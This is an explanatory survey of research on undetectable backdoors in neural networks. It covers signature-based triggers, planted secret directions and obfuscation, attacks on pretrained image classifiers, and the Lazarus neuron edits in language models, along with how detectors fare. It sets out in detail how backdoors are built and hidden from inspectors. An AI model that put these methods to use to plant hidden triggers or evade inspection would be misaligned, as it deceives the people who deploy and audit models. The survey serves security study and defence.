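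Alex saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers, so a person must have designed the network. Its last layers tested whether 16 computed bytes matched 16 stored ones. For a computed byte v and a stored byte x, they calculated

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 · ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

This is 1 if v equals x and 0 for every other whole number. The final neuron added the 16 results with a bias of −15, which made it a 16-input AND gate. Alex could read the stored bytes from the biases, so he knew what the rest of the network had to produce, but not which input would produce it.

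He first tried to solve the network as a system of equations with whole-number unknowns. He simplified it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. He then restated the problem in 200,000 yes/no variables. A day of computing cut these to 20,000, and then progress stopped.

Alex next considered what kind of function a puzzle designer would choose to defeat such a search. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which suggested a hash function. He fed text into the network, computed several common hashes of the same text with ordinary software, and compared them with the values in the second-to-last layer. The MD5 hash matched. He had identified the function without inverting it or tracing the circuit that computed it.

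The network also had a bug that made it store the length wrongly for inputs longer than 32 characters, so it no longer gave the correct MD5 hash for them. Alex spent two days tracing the bug but couldn't use it to reverse the hash. When he wrote to Jane Street, he learned that it was unintentional.

Alex finally found the answer by guessing. The designers had left hints that it was two lowercase English words separated by a space. He had already tried the 10,000 most common words without success, but a larger list worked. If the designers had chosen a long random string, he would have known which function the network computed, which result it checked for and what happened on a match, but he still couldn't have found the matching input. Cryptographers can now construct pairs of inputs with the same MD5 hash, but that doesn't help anyone find an input that produces a given hash.

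### A backdoor built from a checksum

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to add a cryptographic backdoor to any classifier, two years before *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, and might sell this as a service. The bank will test the classifier before using it.

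A simpler version of the backdoor uses a checksum, a short value computed from the whole input. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and picks a secret string v of n bits. For each group, the network computes 1 if the count of non-negative numbers is odd and 0 if it is even. The check passes only if these n bits match v. When it passes, the network replaces its normal answer with the one indicated by the sign of a particular number in the input, which the attacker can set.

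The table shows a check with three groups of two numbers, where v is 0, 0, 1.

| Group | Numbers | Non-negative numbers | Result | Required | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2 | −0.2, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 becomes 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.5, −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 becomes 0.1 |

An attacker can make any input pass by changing at most one sign per group, and can choose the answer by changing at most one more. If the attacker picks v at random, the probability that a given input passes by accident is 2^−n, where n is the number of groups. That is one in eight for three groups, but Goldwasser and colleagues consider much larger values, such as n = 2,048, for which ordinary testing would almost certainly not set off the backdoor.

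Anyone who reads the weights can see the checksum test and copy v. Even without the weights, someone can learn to use the backdoor from enough triggered inputs. They need only one if they already know the groups, because its checksum is v.

Storing a hash of the secret instead of the secret itself would solve only the first problem. The trigger would still be one fixed string, so anyone who saw it in use could reuse it.

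### Replacing the checksum with a signature

Diffie and Hellman called for a digital equivalent of a written signature, which anyone could check but only the signer could produce. In a modern digital signature scheme, the signer keeps a signing key sk secret and publishes the matching verification key vk. The signer uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message m, and anyone can run Verify(vk, m, σ), which accepts or rejects it.

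In a secure signature scheme, an opponent who has the verification key vk and can obtain signatures on many messages of their choice still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature they weren't given. Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier theorems showing that such a scheme can be built from any one-way function.

In their second construction, the backdoored model contains the verification key. The model treats its input as three parts: a single bit y that encodes the answer the attacker wants, a block of bits σ that may hold a signature, and everything else, w. If h is the original model, with outputs between −1 and 1, the backdoored model gives

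(−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts

h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker sets y, signs the pair (w, y) with the secret key and writes the signature over σ. With an n-bit signature, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. The attacker therefore needs an input, such as a photograph, with room for a signature where small changes go unnoticed. A short form may not have enough room.

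Checking a signature takes many steps in sequence, but a network has a fixed number of layers. In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the attacker therefore includes every intermediate step of the verification in the trigger, as part of the signature. The network then only has to check in parallel that each step follows from the previous ones and combine the results in one large AND. This makes the trigger longer, but the check needs only a few layers.

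#### Why finding a trigger would mean forging a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the signing key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different outputs. This holds even for someone who has the full description of the backdoored model. The proof assumes that a search program can find such an input, and derives a contradiction:

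1. A forger has a verification key but not the matching signing key.
2. The forger takes any ordinary model and adds the check to it. This requires only the verification key, so the result is exactly what an attacker would have built.
3. The forger runs the search program, which returns an input (w, y, σ) on which the two models differ.
4. The models can differ only where the check accepts, so σ must be a valid signature for (w, y).
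5. The forger has now produced a signature without the signing key. A secure signature scheme makes this infeasible, so the search program can't exist.

The argument holds however the search program works, so it covers random testing, red-teaming (in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour), close study of every weight, and methods nobody has invented yet. The proof assumes only that the searcher has realistic computing power, that the signature scheme is secure and that the signing key stays secret.

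Because the signatures are unforgeable, ordinary inputs must also almost never set off the backdoor. Otherwise a forger could obtain signatures just by feeding ordinary inputs to the model. The backdoored model is therefore as accurate as the original, and it has no near-triggers like those found with the rank-one edits and the section-sign backdoors.

Gradient search fails because it has nothing to follow. Neural Cleanse can improve a patch in small steps because each step raises the score of the attacker's label slightly. A signature check rejects a signature with one wrong bit as firmly as a random string, so the model's output gives no hint that the search is getting closer. (Fine-tuning tends to leave the check alone, as it does a dormant AND gate.)

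Goldwasser and colleagues call this backdoor black-box undetectable, which means no feasible test can distinguish the backdoored model from the original by sending inputs and looking at the outputs. A search can still find flaws that the backdoored model shares with the original, such as adversarial examples.

### Triggers that nobody can copy

Someone may record a triggered input when an attacker uses the backdoor, but in this construction the recording is of little use because the signature covers the rest of the input. If a clerk at the bank copied the signature from one approved application onto another, the check would reject it because the second application contains a different name and income. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

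The formal definition of a non-replicable backdoor compares two adversaries. Both have the backdoored model, but only the first can also request triggered versions of inputs it chooses, any reasonable number of times. Each tries to find two similar inputs that receive different outputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if the first adversary's chance of success is at most negligibly higher than the second's.

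The definition has to compare the two adversaries because most classifiers have adversarial examples even without a backdoor, and either adversary might find them. The first adversary is also not allowed to return a triggered input that it was given. Otherwise it could win by pairing that input with a slightly different one that lacks a valid signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the signature backdoor meets the definition by showing how the second adversary can imitate the first. The second adversary generates a signing key and a matching verification key, puts the verification key into its model, and runs the first adversary on the altered model. With the signing key, it can supply every triggered input that the first adversary requests. Whatever the first adversary eventually finds can't contain a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery. It must therefore exploit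 a weakness of the original classifier, so it works just as well on the model that the second adversary started with.

This means the dishonest training company can sell doctored applications without teaching its customers how to make their own. A defender who catches one triggered input can prove that the backdoor exists and reproduce the payload by running the input again, but can't use that input to test what the model would do with the trigger in other circumstances.

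### Trying it on image classifiers

Goldwasser and colleagues proved theorems but ran no experiments. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers. They hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of the pixel values, which changes the colours too little for people to notice. A verifier beside the classifier extracts both from each image. If the signature is valid, the verifier replaces the classifier's answer with a wrong one. The message includes the correct label so that the verifier can output a different one.

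On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the classifier was right 92.29% of the time when the signature was in the wrong place and 0.80% when it was in the right place. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the figures were 80.11% and 1.03%. On both, the classifier was essentially as accurate as a clean model when there was no valid trigger.

Longer signatures need larger images. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512-bit signatures, which fit into the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR10 image. Dilithium2, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, has signatures of about 19,000 bits, so Ngo and colleagues could use it only on ImageNet.

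Speed was a bigger problem. With Dilithium2, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running the classifier. The verifier has to attempt this extraction on every image to check for a signature, so a suspicious customer might notice the delay even without seeing the weights. The proof of black-box undetectability covers only the model's outputs, not how long they take.

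The verifier is a separate block, so this backdoor, like the one in *ImpNet*, isn't in the classifier's weights. In Ngo and colleagues' attack scenario, the trainer gives the customer the finished classifier, but the backdoor stays hidden only if the customer never looks inside. Draguns and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor of this general kind in transformer language models in 2024.

#### Protective uses

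The same check can work in the model owner's favour, and Ngo and colleagues tested three such uses:

- **Watermarking.** The owner chooses 100 pictures of handwritten digits and assigns them arbitrary labels. An auditor who has the owner's signatures can query a suspect model, and if it gives those labels, the model is probably a stolen copy.
- **User authentication.** The model gives correct answers only to someone with a valid key.
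- **Leak tracing.** Each user's copy gives a different set of labels for the same 100 pictures, so a leaked copy identifies the user it came from.

| Use | What the figures measure | CIFAR10, valid → invalid | ImageNet, valid → invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Owner's labels reproduced, with valid and invalid signatures | 100% → 14% | 100% → 0% |
| User authentication | Ordinary accuracy, with valid and invalid keys | 92.26% → 9.91% | 80.11% → 0.09% |
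| Leak tracing | Labels reproduced, for the right user and for other users | 100% → 10.04% | 100% → 0.10% |

In the leak-tracing test with 100 simulated users, the highest match between any copy and another user's labels was 23% on CIFAR10 and 2% on ImageNet, so a leak is unlikely to be traced to the wrong user.

All three uses depend on people having only query access, which Ngo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This is a serious problem for the watermark, because someone who steals the whole model also gets the verifier and could delete it. The proof that the watermark survives changes to the classifier assumes that the verifier stays unchanged. The watermark also can't stop a competitor from training a new model on the original's answers. The authentication system has a different weakness, because users submit their secret signing key with each query, whereas a signature scheme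 normally lets people prove who they are without revealing that key.

### Finding the lock without the key

Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to hide the check in their signature construction from someone who reads the weights. An inspector may therefore find the check but still lack the signing key needed to produce a trigger. Answering three of the four questions about a backdoor doesn't require that key.

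The first question is whether a backdoor is present. A loan classifier does not need to verify digital signatures, so finding a signature check is strong grounds for rejecting the model, unless the supplier has declared the check as a watermark.

The inspector can also learn what the backdoor does, because in this construction the payload follows directly from the formula. If the payload were more complicated, the inspector could overwrite the result of the check with "accept" and run the model to observe the behavior. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns finding an input that passes the check, not changing the result inside the model.

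Removing the backdoor is just as simple in principle. If the inspector fixes the result of the check at "reject", the formula reduces to the original model h, with no loss of accuracy. The inspector can also leave the model unchanged and use the verification key to run Verify on each incoming input. This filter catches every triggered input and has practically no false positives, because ordinary inputs don't contain valid signatures.

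All of this depends on recognising the check and separating it from the rest of the model. Alex needed days to recognise MD5 in a network that computed nothing else and had conspicuous whole-number weights. Recognising a check spread among the billions of weights in a language model would presumably be much harder.

An inspector might also find a flaw in how the backdoor's cryptographic check was built. Signature schemes work on bits, but neural networks work on real numbers. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, found that the natural way of building a block cipher (a common kind of encryption) from ReLU neurons is insecure if an attacker can feed it numbers other than 0 and 1. Their attack succeeded every time against a full implementation of the standard cipher AES-128. They also developed a provably secure method for building such functions, which adds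 a fixed number of layers and a modest number of neurons.

A signature check contains no secret key for such an attack to steal, but a carelessly built one might accept fractional "bits" that aren't a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using only the sign of each input number, which turns any input back into bits. A language model's user can enter only tokens, but an inspector can insert any vector at any layer and so has more ways to look for such faults. A vector that activates the backdoor may not correspond to any text, though, so finding one wouldn't necessarily reveal the real trigger.

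An attacker who expects inspection will also want to hide the part of the network that checks for the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues made some progress on this by using signatures based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A network only four layers deep can check these signatures, and the researchers expect such a network to look more like an ordinary trained one. They couldn't prove that an inspector couldn't tell the two apart.

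## Can a backdoor's presence be hidden from someone who reads every weight?

An attacker can get past an inspector who rejects any model containing a signature check only by making the backdoored model look like one an honest supplier could have delivered. Cryptographers have proved that this is possible for some kinds of model. The relevance of these proofs to real models depends mostly on their definition of an honest supplier.

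### Three versions of the guessing game

In the cryptographers' game, a tester guesses whether a model came from an honest procedure or from the attacker's. A tester who is right with probability p has an advantage of |2p − 1|. Random guessing gives 0, being right 55% of the time gives 0.1, and being right every time gives 1. A backdoor is undetectable if every permitted tester's advantage shrinks towards 0 as the model grows. The three versions of the game permit different testers.

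| Version | What the tester receives | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Feasible |
| Computational white-box | Every weight and the architecture | Feasible |
| Statistical white-box | Every weight and the architecture | Unlimited |

"Feasible" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

In the statistical version, the best possible advantage equals the total variation distance between the two procedures. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two procedures give each possible model. If the honest procedure produces models A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the attacker's procedure produces them with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance is (10% + 0% + 10%)/2 = 10%. The best tester answers "honest" for A and "backdoored" for C, and more computing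 time can't improve on that.

All three versions compare the attacker's procedure with a particular honest procedure. If honest suppliers never use that honest procedure in practice, an inspector might reject the backdoored model because it looks odd, even though the proof is correct.

### Honest training on rigged random numbers

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved computational white-box undetectability for random-feature models. The first layer of such a model has random weights that stay fixed, and training only determines how the model uses that layer's outputs. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof holds even if the tester sees those numbers and the training data.

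One of their two constructions uses a network with a single layer of ReLU neurons. Neuron i computes ReLU(g_i · x), and the network compares the combined activations with a threshold. In the honest version, each weight vector g_i consists of independent standard normal numbers, so it varies equally in every direction. The attacker instead picks a secret direction ν with few nonzero entries and draws

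g_i = e_i + √θ · c_i · ν

where e_i is an honest random vector, c_i is a single random number and θ sets the strength. The variance along ν is now 1 + θ instead of 1.

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of ν to the input. This raises the pre-activations of some neurons and lowers those of others, by larger amounts than in an honest network. ReLU passes on the increases but cuts off decreases at zero, so the combined activation rises and can cross the threshold. Ordinary inputs correlate only weakly with ν, so they rarely have this effect.

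An inspector might try a spectral test, which looks for a direction in which the weights vary unusually strongly. But a limited sample of random vectors always varies more in some directions than in others. With 512 neurons that have 512 input weights each, pure noise of variance 1 will produce some direction with a measured variance of nearly 4, so a planted direction with a true variance of 1.5 doesn't stand out.

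The planted direction would stand out to an inspector who knew which entries of ν were nonzero and looked only at those. But if 22 of the 512 entries are nonzero, there are about 2 × 10^38 possible sets to consider. Detecting the planted direction is a problem called sparse PCA, which cryptographers assume no feasible method can solve. They base this assumption on a puzzle about friendships. In a large group where each pair of people are friends with probability one half, someone may have secretly picked k people and made them all friends with one another. Deciding whether this happened appears infeasible when k is below the square root of the group's size.

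Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction uses random Fourier features, which are waves of the form cos(2π(g · x + b)) with a random g. The attacker chooses a secret vector s and draws each g so that g · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the classifier's answer. A spectral test can miss this too, because it measures how much the values of g · s vary, not whether they cluster around evenly spaced points. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as do leading encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers.

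The result also limits what a customer can learn about robustness. Suppose a training method of this kind always produced classifiers without adversarial examples. An attacker who could backdoor that method undetectably would produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no feasible test could distinguish it from a robust one.

Both constructions apply only to networks with one hidden layer of random weights, whereas nearly all layers of a modern network are trained. They also lack the signature backdoor's protection against copying, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and learn the secret direction.

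### Obfuscating every model

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method. They did this by redefining an honest supplier as one that trains a model, obfuscates it and releases only the obfuscated version. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A supplier might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

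The proof needs a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no feasible test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A simplified version of the argument has three steps:

1. The honest supplier obfuscates an ordinary model h.
2. Now add a check to h before obfuscating it. The check applies a function G to part of the input and opens a backdoor if the result equals a stored string r. If r is random and much longer than the inputs to G, almost certainly no input produces it. The check then never passes, so the program still behaves exactly like h. Obfuscation therefore makes it indistinguishable from the honest model, once both programs have the same size.
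3. Replace r with G(k) for a secret k. If the outputs of G look random to anyone who doesn't know k, no feasible test notices the replacement. But now k opens the backdoor.

Cryptographers can build a suitable G from any one-way function. Kalavasis and colleagues' full construction also prevents people from copying triggers. To apply it to a neural network, the researchers convert the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network.

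An attacker can hide a key in the least significant bits of an image's pixels, but the text given to a language model has no equivalent. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

This is the most general of the white-box results, but it has little relevance to the models people download today. Honest suppliers don't release obfuscated circuits, so an inspector who found one in place of the usual attention heads and MLPs could reject the model without deciding whether it has a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that this kind of obfuscation remains impractical.

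### A secret that survives unlimited computing

Both of those results assume that the tester's computing time is limited. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that assumption for a class of deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of random normal numbers. It turns n input numbers into m outputs, where m is much smaller than n, and training never changes it.
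- The later layers have bounded distortion. Together they form a function g for which α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖, so they can't stretch or shrink any distance too much.
- The inputs are lists of whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The first condition has a precedent in engineering, where random matrices of this kind are already used to compress data. Such a matrix reduces the size of inputs while roughly preserving the distances between them.

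#### Planting the secret

The attacker picks a secret vector z whose n entries are each 1 or −1 at random, then chooses A so that Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the rest of the network receives nearly the same values for x + z as for x, for every input x.

To make a suitable row of A, the attacker can draw an honest random row r and remove the part that points along z:

a = r − ((r · z)/n) z

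For example, let z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and r = (0.6, −0.2, −1.1, 0.9). Then r · z = 0.6, and subtracting 0.15z from r gives the new row a = (0.45, −0.05, −1.25, 0.75). For the input x = (3, 0, 2, 5), the original row gives 4.1 for x and 4.7 for x + z, while the new row gives 2.6 for both.

In a larger layer, each weight changes even less, typically by about 1/√n. For a 784-pixel image, that is about 0.04, while the weights have a typical size of 1. Bogdanov and colleagues also add a tiny random remainder, so a · z is very small instead of exactly zero.

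#### Why reading the matrix doesn't help

The proof depends on N(A), the number of vectors z that a matrix A sends almost to zero. There are 2^n possible choices of z, so when n is much larger than m, even a random matrix with nothing planted in it sends some of them almost to zero by chance. Planting multiplies the probability of A by a factor proportional to N(A), because a matrix with twice as many suitable vectors can arise in twice as many ways.

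If N(A) were the same for every matrix, planted matrices would follow exactly the same distribution as honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that N(A) varies only slightly, and conclude that the total variation distance between the two distributions is of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. The rest of training treats both kinds of matrix identically, so it can't increase this distance.

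An inspector with unlimited time could find z by trying every possibility. But the same search would also find suitable vectors in an honestly generated matrix, so finding one wouldn't show that anybody had planted it.

The guarantee is nevertheless weaker than cryptographers usually want, because √(m/n) shrinks slowly. Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that achieves an advantage of this order. It adds up the squares of all the entries of A. In an honest matrix, the total is mn on average, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). In a planted matrix, it is lower by about m, because each row has lost the part along z. A normal approximation gives the following advantages:

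| Inputs (n) | Outputs of first layer (m) | 2^(n/m) | Advantage of the sum-of-squares test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 8 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10^30 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10^301 | 0.9% |

The first row has the dimensions of Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration network. "Undetectable" is an overstatement for a network of that size, since a tester could answer correctly about 58% of the time by adding up squares. The values in the third column are relevant to how useful the secret is.

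#### What the owner of the secret gains

A backdoor is pointless if other people can do the same thing without the key, z. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define a backdoor's strength as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest output difference that anyone without z can feasibly achieve between two distinct inputs, and the denominator is the largest output difference between x and x + z over all inputs x. A ratio above 1 means that the owner can bring the outputs of two distinct inputs closer together than anyone without z feasibly can.

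The strength is provably at least of order 2^(n/m) divided by √(nm) and the distortion β/α, again up to smaller factors. The upper limit on distortion ensures that the later layers keep the outputs for x and x + z close together. The lower limit ensures that anyone who finds two inputs with nearly equal outputs has also found a vector of whole numbers that A sends almost to zero. Finding such a vector is infeasible if standard lattice problems are hard. The strength result therefore still assumes limited computing power, though the undetectability result does not.

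Goldwasser and colleagues' Fourier construction fails this test. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that its strength is below 1, which means people without the key can feasibly find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the key is of little use to the attacker.

The newer construction lets the owner of a secret key change every number in an input while leaving the output nearly the same, which is called a collision. This could be harmful in a system that decides whether two images match, because the owner could produce a different image that the system treats as the same one. But the backdoor has no payload, so the owner can't use it to make the model give a chosen answer or carry out a command. The developer could also use the key to prove they trained the model, since anyone can check that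 the inputs 0 and z give nearly the same output.

#### The demonstrations

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small network that converts Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing into vectors, with similar items meant to get similar vectors. A simple classifier using these vectors was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for linear models, so the three conditions still allow some useful learning. In their example, the vector for an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the original picture's vector than the vector for a different ankle boot was.

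They also tested how easily an outsider could find collisions in a single layer. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted vector gave an output of length 1.6 × 10^−10. The best of three search methods got the length down to 0.03, which is almost 200 million times as large. A standard test for normally distributed numbers found nothing unusual in any row of a planted matrix with 100 inputs and 30 outputs.

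These results look better than the theorem predicts because the experiments go beyond what it covers. In an honest matrix with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, no vector of ones and minus ones should give outputs much below about 0.01. A tester with unlimited time who found one giving 10^−10 would know that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect, but haven't proved, that no feasible test would succeed. The attacker can't make the planted output arbitrarily small, because a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors would then recover z.

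### Pretrained image classifiers

Bogdanov and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that used more realistic networks. The first, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, starts with a finished image classifier and changes only its last, fully connected layers. For each neuron it alters, the attack replaces the input weights w with

w + η + ξs

where η is random noise on every weight, s is a secret sparse direction shared by the layer's altered neurons, and ξ is a random number that differs from neuron to neuron. The noise hides the backdoor, and ξs carries it.

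The trigger is a faint pattern that covers the whole image and changes each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels. An optimisation algorithm finds a pattern that makes the unaltered early layers produce a vector with a large component along the secret direction s. Neurons with a positive ξ then respond more strongly, which creates a signal along another secret direction for the next layer. In the last layer, the attacker's label has the largest ξ.

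In the proof, the honest model is the original classifier with the noise η but without ξs. Even a tester who knows the original weights can only subtract them and then try to distinguish plain noise from noise with extra variance in a secret sparse direction, which is the sparse PCA problem again.

The experiments used three kinds of network, including a vision transformer (ViT), and three datasets. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

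| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object photographs (CIFAR-10) | Small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| Object photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Object photographs (CIFAR-10) | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
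| House numbers (SVHN) | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Adding only the noise changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but the full attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 7.0 to 9.1 points. An inspector who knew how accurate the clean model should be could often identify the backdoored one without reading any weights. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit of very wide layers, but it suggests that these networks are too small for the guarantee to apply. The vision transformers would be harder to catch this way because they lost at most 1.4 points.

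Three existing detectors did poorly. Each examined 90 backdoored models and the 90 matching models that had only the noise.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Noise-only models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Neural Cleanse looks for small triggers, so it unsurprisingly missed one that covers the whole image. FeatureRE, which searches the network's internal features instead, flagged nearly every model in some settings and none in the others. Only UNICORN, which combines the two approaches, did noticeably better than chance. These failures are consistent with the theorem, but tests of three detectors, none designed for this attack, can't confirm a claim about all feasible detectors.

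Fine-tuning the altered layers on a few hundred clean images affected the backdoor very differently across networks. After 20 passes, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time in two of the three networks that classify object photographs. In the ResNet-18 that classifies house numbers, the trigger's success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

#### Is a model with added noise an honest model?

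The second study, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), objects that the proof compares the backdoored model with the wrong reference model. The reference is the original trained classifier with artificial noise added, which ordinary training wouldn't produce.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* already addresses part of this objection. The noise barely changes the classifier's answers and doesn't create a backdoor, so flagging the reference model is a false alarm. On this view, a correct detector must tell the two models apart, which the proof shows no feasible detector can do.

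That reply works if a detector has to be right about every conceivable model, but a real inspector only has to be right about the models people actually supply. If honest suppliers don't add this kind of noise, the inspector could flag every model that has it and catch the backdoored ones with few false alarms. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't compare the backdoored model with the original. An inspector who has the original could find the noise by subtracting the original weights. Without the original, the inspector would have to recognise the noise among trained weights, and neither study establishes how hard that is.

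### Directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues avoid adding noise by using a direction that training has created. A network that can tell ships from trucks must represent them differently, so some direction in its internal activations leads from one to the other. They find this direction with a simple classifier, keep only its largest entries, and stretch the weights of a layer near the end of the network along the resulting direction. They then merge that layer into the output layer, so the finished model has the usual architecture. They also optimise a faint pattern that pushes a picture's activations in the chosen direction.

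The tests covered 16 pairs of classes on a ResNet18 and a vision transformer, using photographs of objects and three sets of medical images. The trigger worked 85–100% of the time on the backdoored models, but the same pattern also worked on the clean model, sometimes almost as often.

| Network | Intended change | Success on clean model | Success on backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 0% | 89% |
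| ResNet18 | Basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% |
| ResNet18 | Ship → truck | 33% | 93% |
| ViT | Car → truck | 91% | 95% |
| ViT | Fat tissue → background | 96% | 100% |

Over all 16 pairs, the edit raised the success rate by 4 to 89 percentage points, or 40 on average. Where the gain was small, the attacker had mostly found an ordinary adversarial example and hardly needed a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues' measure of strength would expose this weakness, but Eggen and colleagues don't report that measure.

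The vision transformers lost at most 3 points of clean accuracy, which Eggen and colleagues fairly describe as minimal, but the ResNet18 for tissue images fell from 93% to 84% in one case. Neural Cleanse didn't detect the backdoor for any of the 16 pairs. Pruning, clipping and added noise left the backdoor with success rates of 35–100%.

Eggen and colleagues have no proof of undetectability. The sparse PCA argument requires a random secret direction and random starting weights, but here both come from training. An inspector with examples of the two classes could estimate the direction. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that this wouldn't help the inspector detect the backdoor, because strong directions are normal in trained networks and nobody knows what their exact distribution should be. They also assume that the customer has no clean model to subtract and can't train one.

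### How the guarantees compare

The table includes the signature backdoor for comparison.

| Construction | Assumptions | Models covered | What the secret allows | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Secure digital signatures | Any classifier | A chosen answer | Black-box |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Lattice problems are hard | One layer of random waves | Reversing the answer, which outsiders can do better | Computational white-box |
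| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU | Sparse PCA is hard | One layer of random neurons | Changing the answer | Computational white-box |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions, plus steganography for text | Networks and language models that honest suppliers also obfuscate | A chosen answer | Computational white-box |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | None for undetectability, hard lattice problems for strength | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer, bounded distortion and whole-number inputs | Collisions between inputs | Statistical white-box |
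| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Sparse PCA is hard, and the noise doesn't change the answers | Pretrained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | A chosen label | Computational white-box, but only against a reference with added noise |
| Eggen and colleagues | An unproved conjecture | Trained image classifiers | Changing one class to another | None proved |

None of the white-box guarantees covers an ordinarily trained transformer language model. Kalavasis and colleagues come closest because they study language models, but their honest models are obfuscated too. The two studies of realistic networks used only images. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* leaves open whether an attacker could find a text trigger that produces the necessary internal signal. Eggen and colleagues expect their method to extend to language but haven't tried it.

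Ordinary transformers do not meet the conditions of Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem. Training changes a language model's first layer. Normalisation gives almost the same result for a vector and its double, which violates the theorem's lower limit on distortion. The theorem also involves adding 1 or −1 to every input number, which makes sense for pixels but has no counterpart in a sequence of tokens.

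Eggen and colleagues point out that Draguns and colleagues' cryptographic backdoor for transformer language models isn't fully undetectable to someone who can read the weights.

Proving whether an ordinary language model can contain an undetectable backdoor would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that honest training produces. Nobody has one, so the question remains open.

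## What has inspection of edited language models found?

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft planted a backdoor they call Lazarus in three ordinary language models and tested several ways of detecting it. Their best detector caught more than 90% of the edited models, but on a large public site it could raise about a thousand false alarms for every correct one.

### What Lazarus changes

Lazarus rewrites fewer than ten neurons in a model's last MLP, about one for each token of the payload. In the smallest of the three models, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, it changes seven neurons out of more than 12,000. It chooses dormant neurons, meaning ones that barely change the model's predictions on ordinary text when switched off. The models have many such neurons. In two of them, Zeng and colleagues switched off 128 at once with almost no effect.

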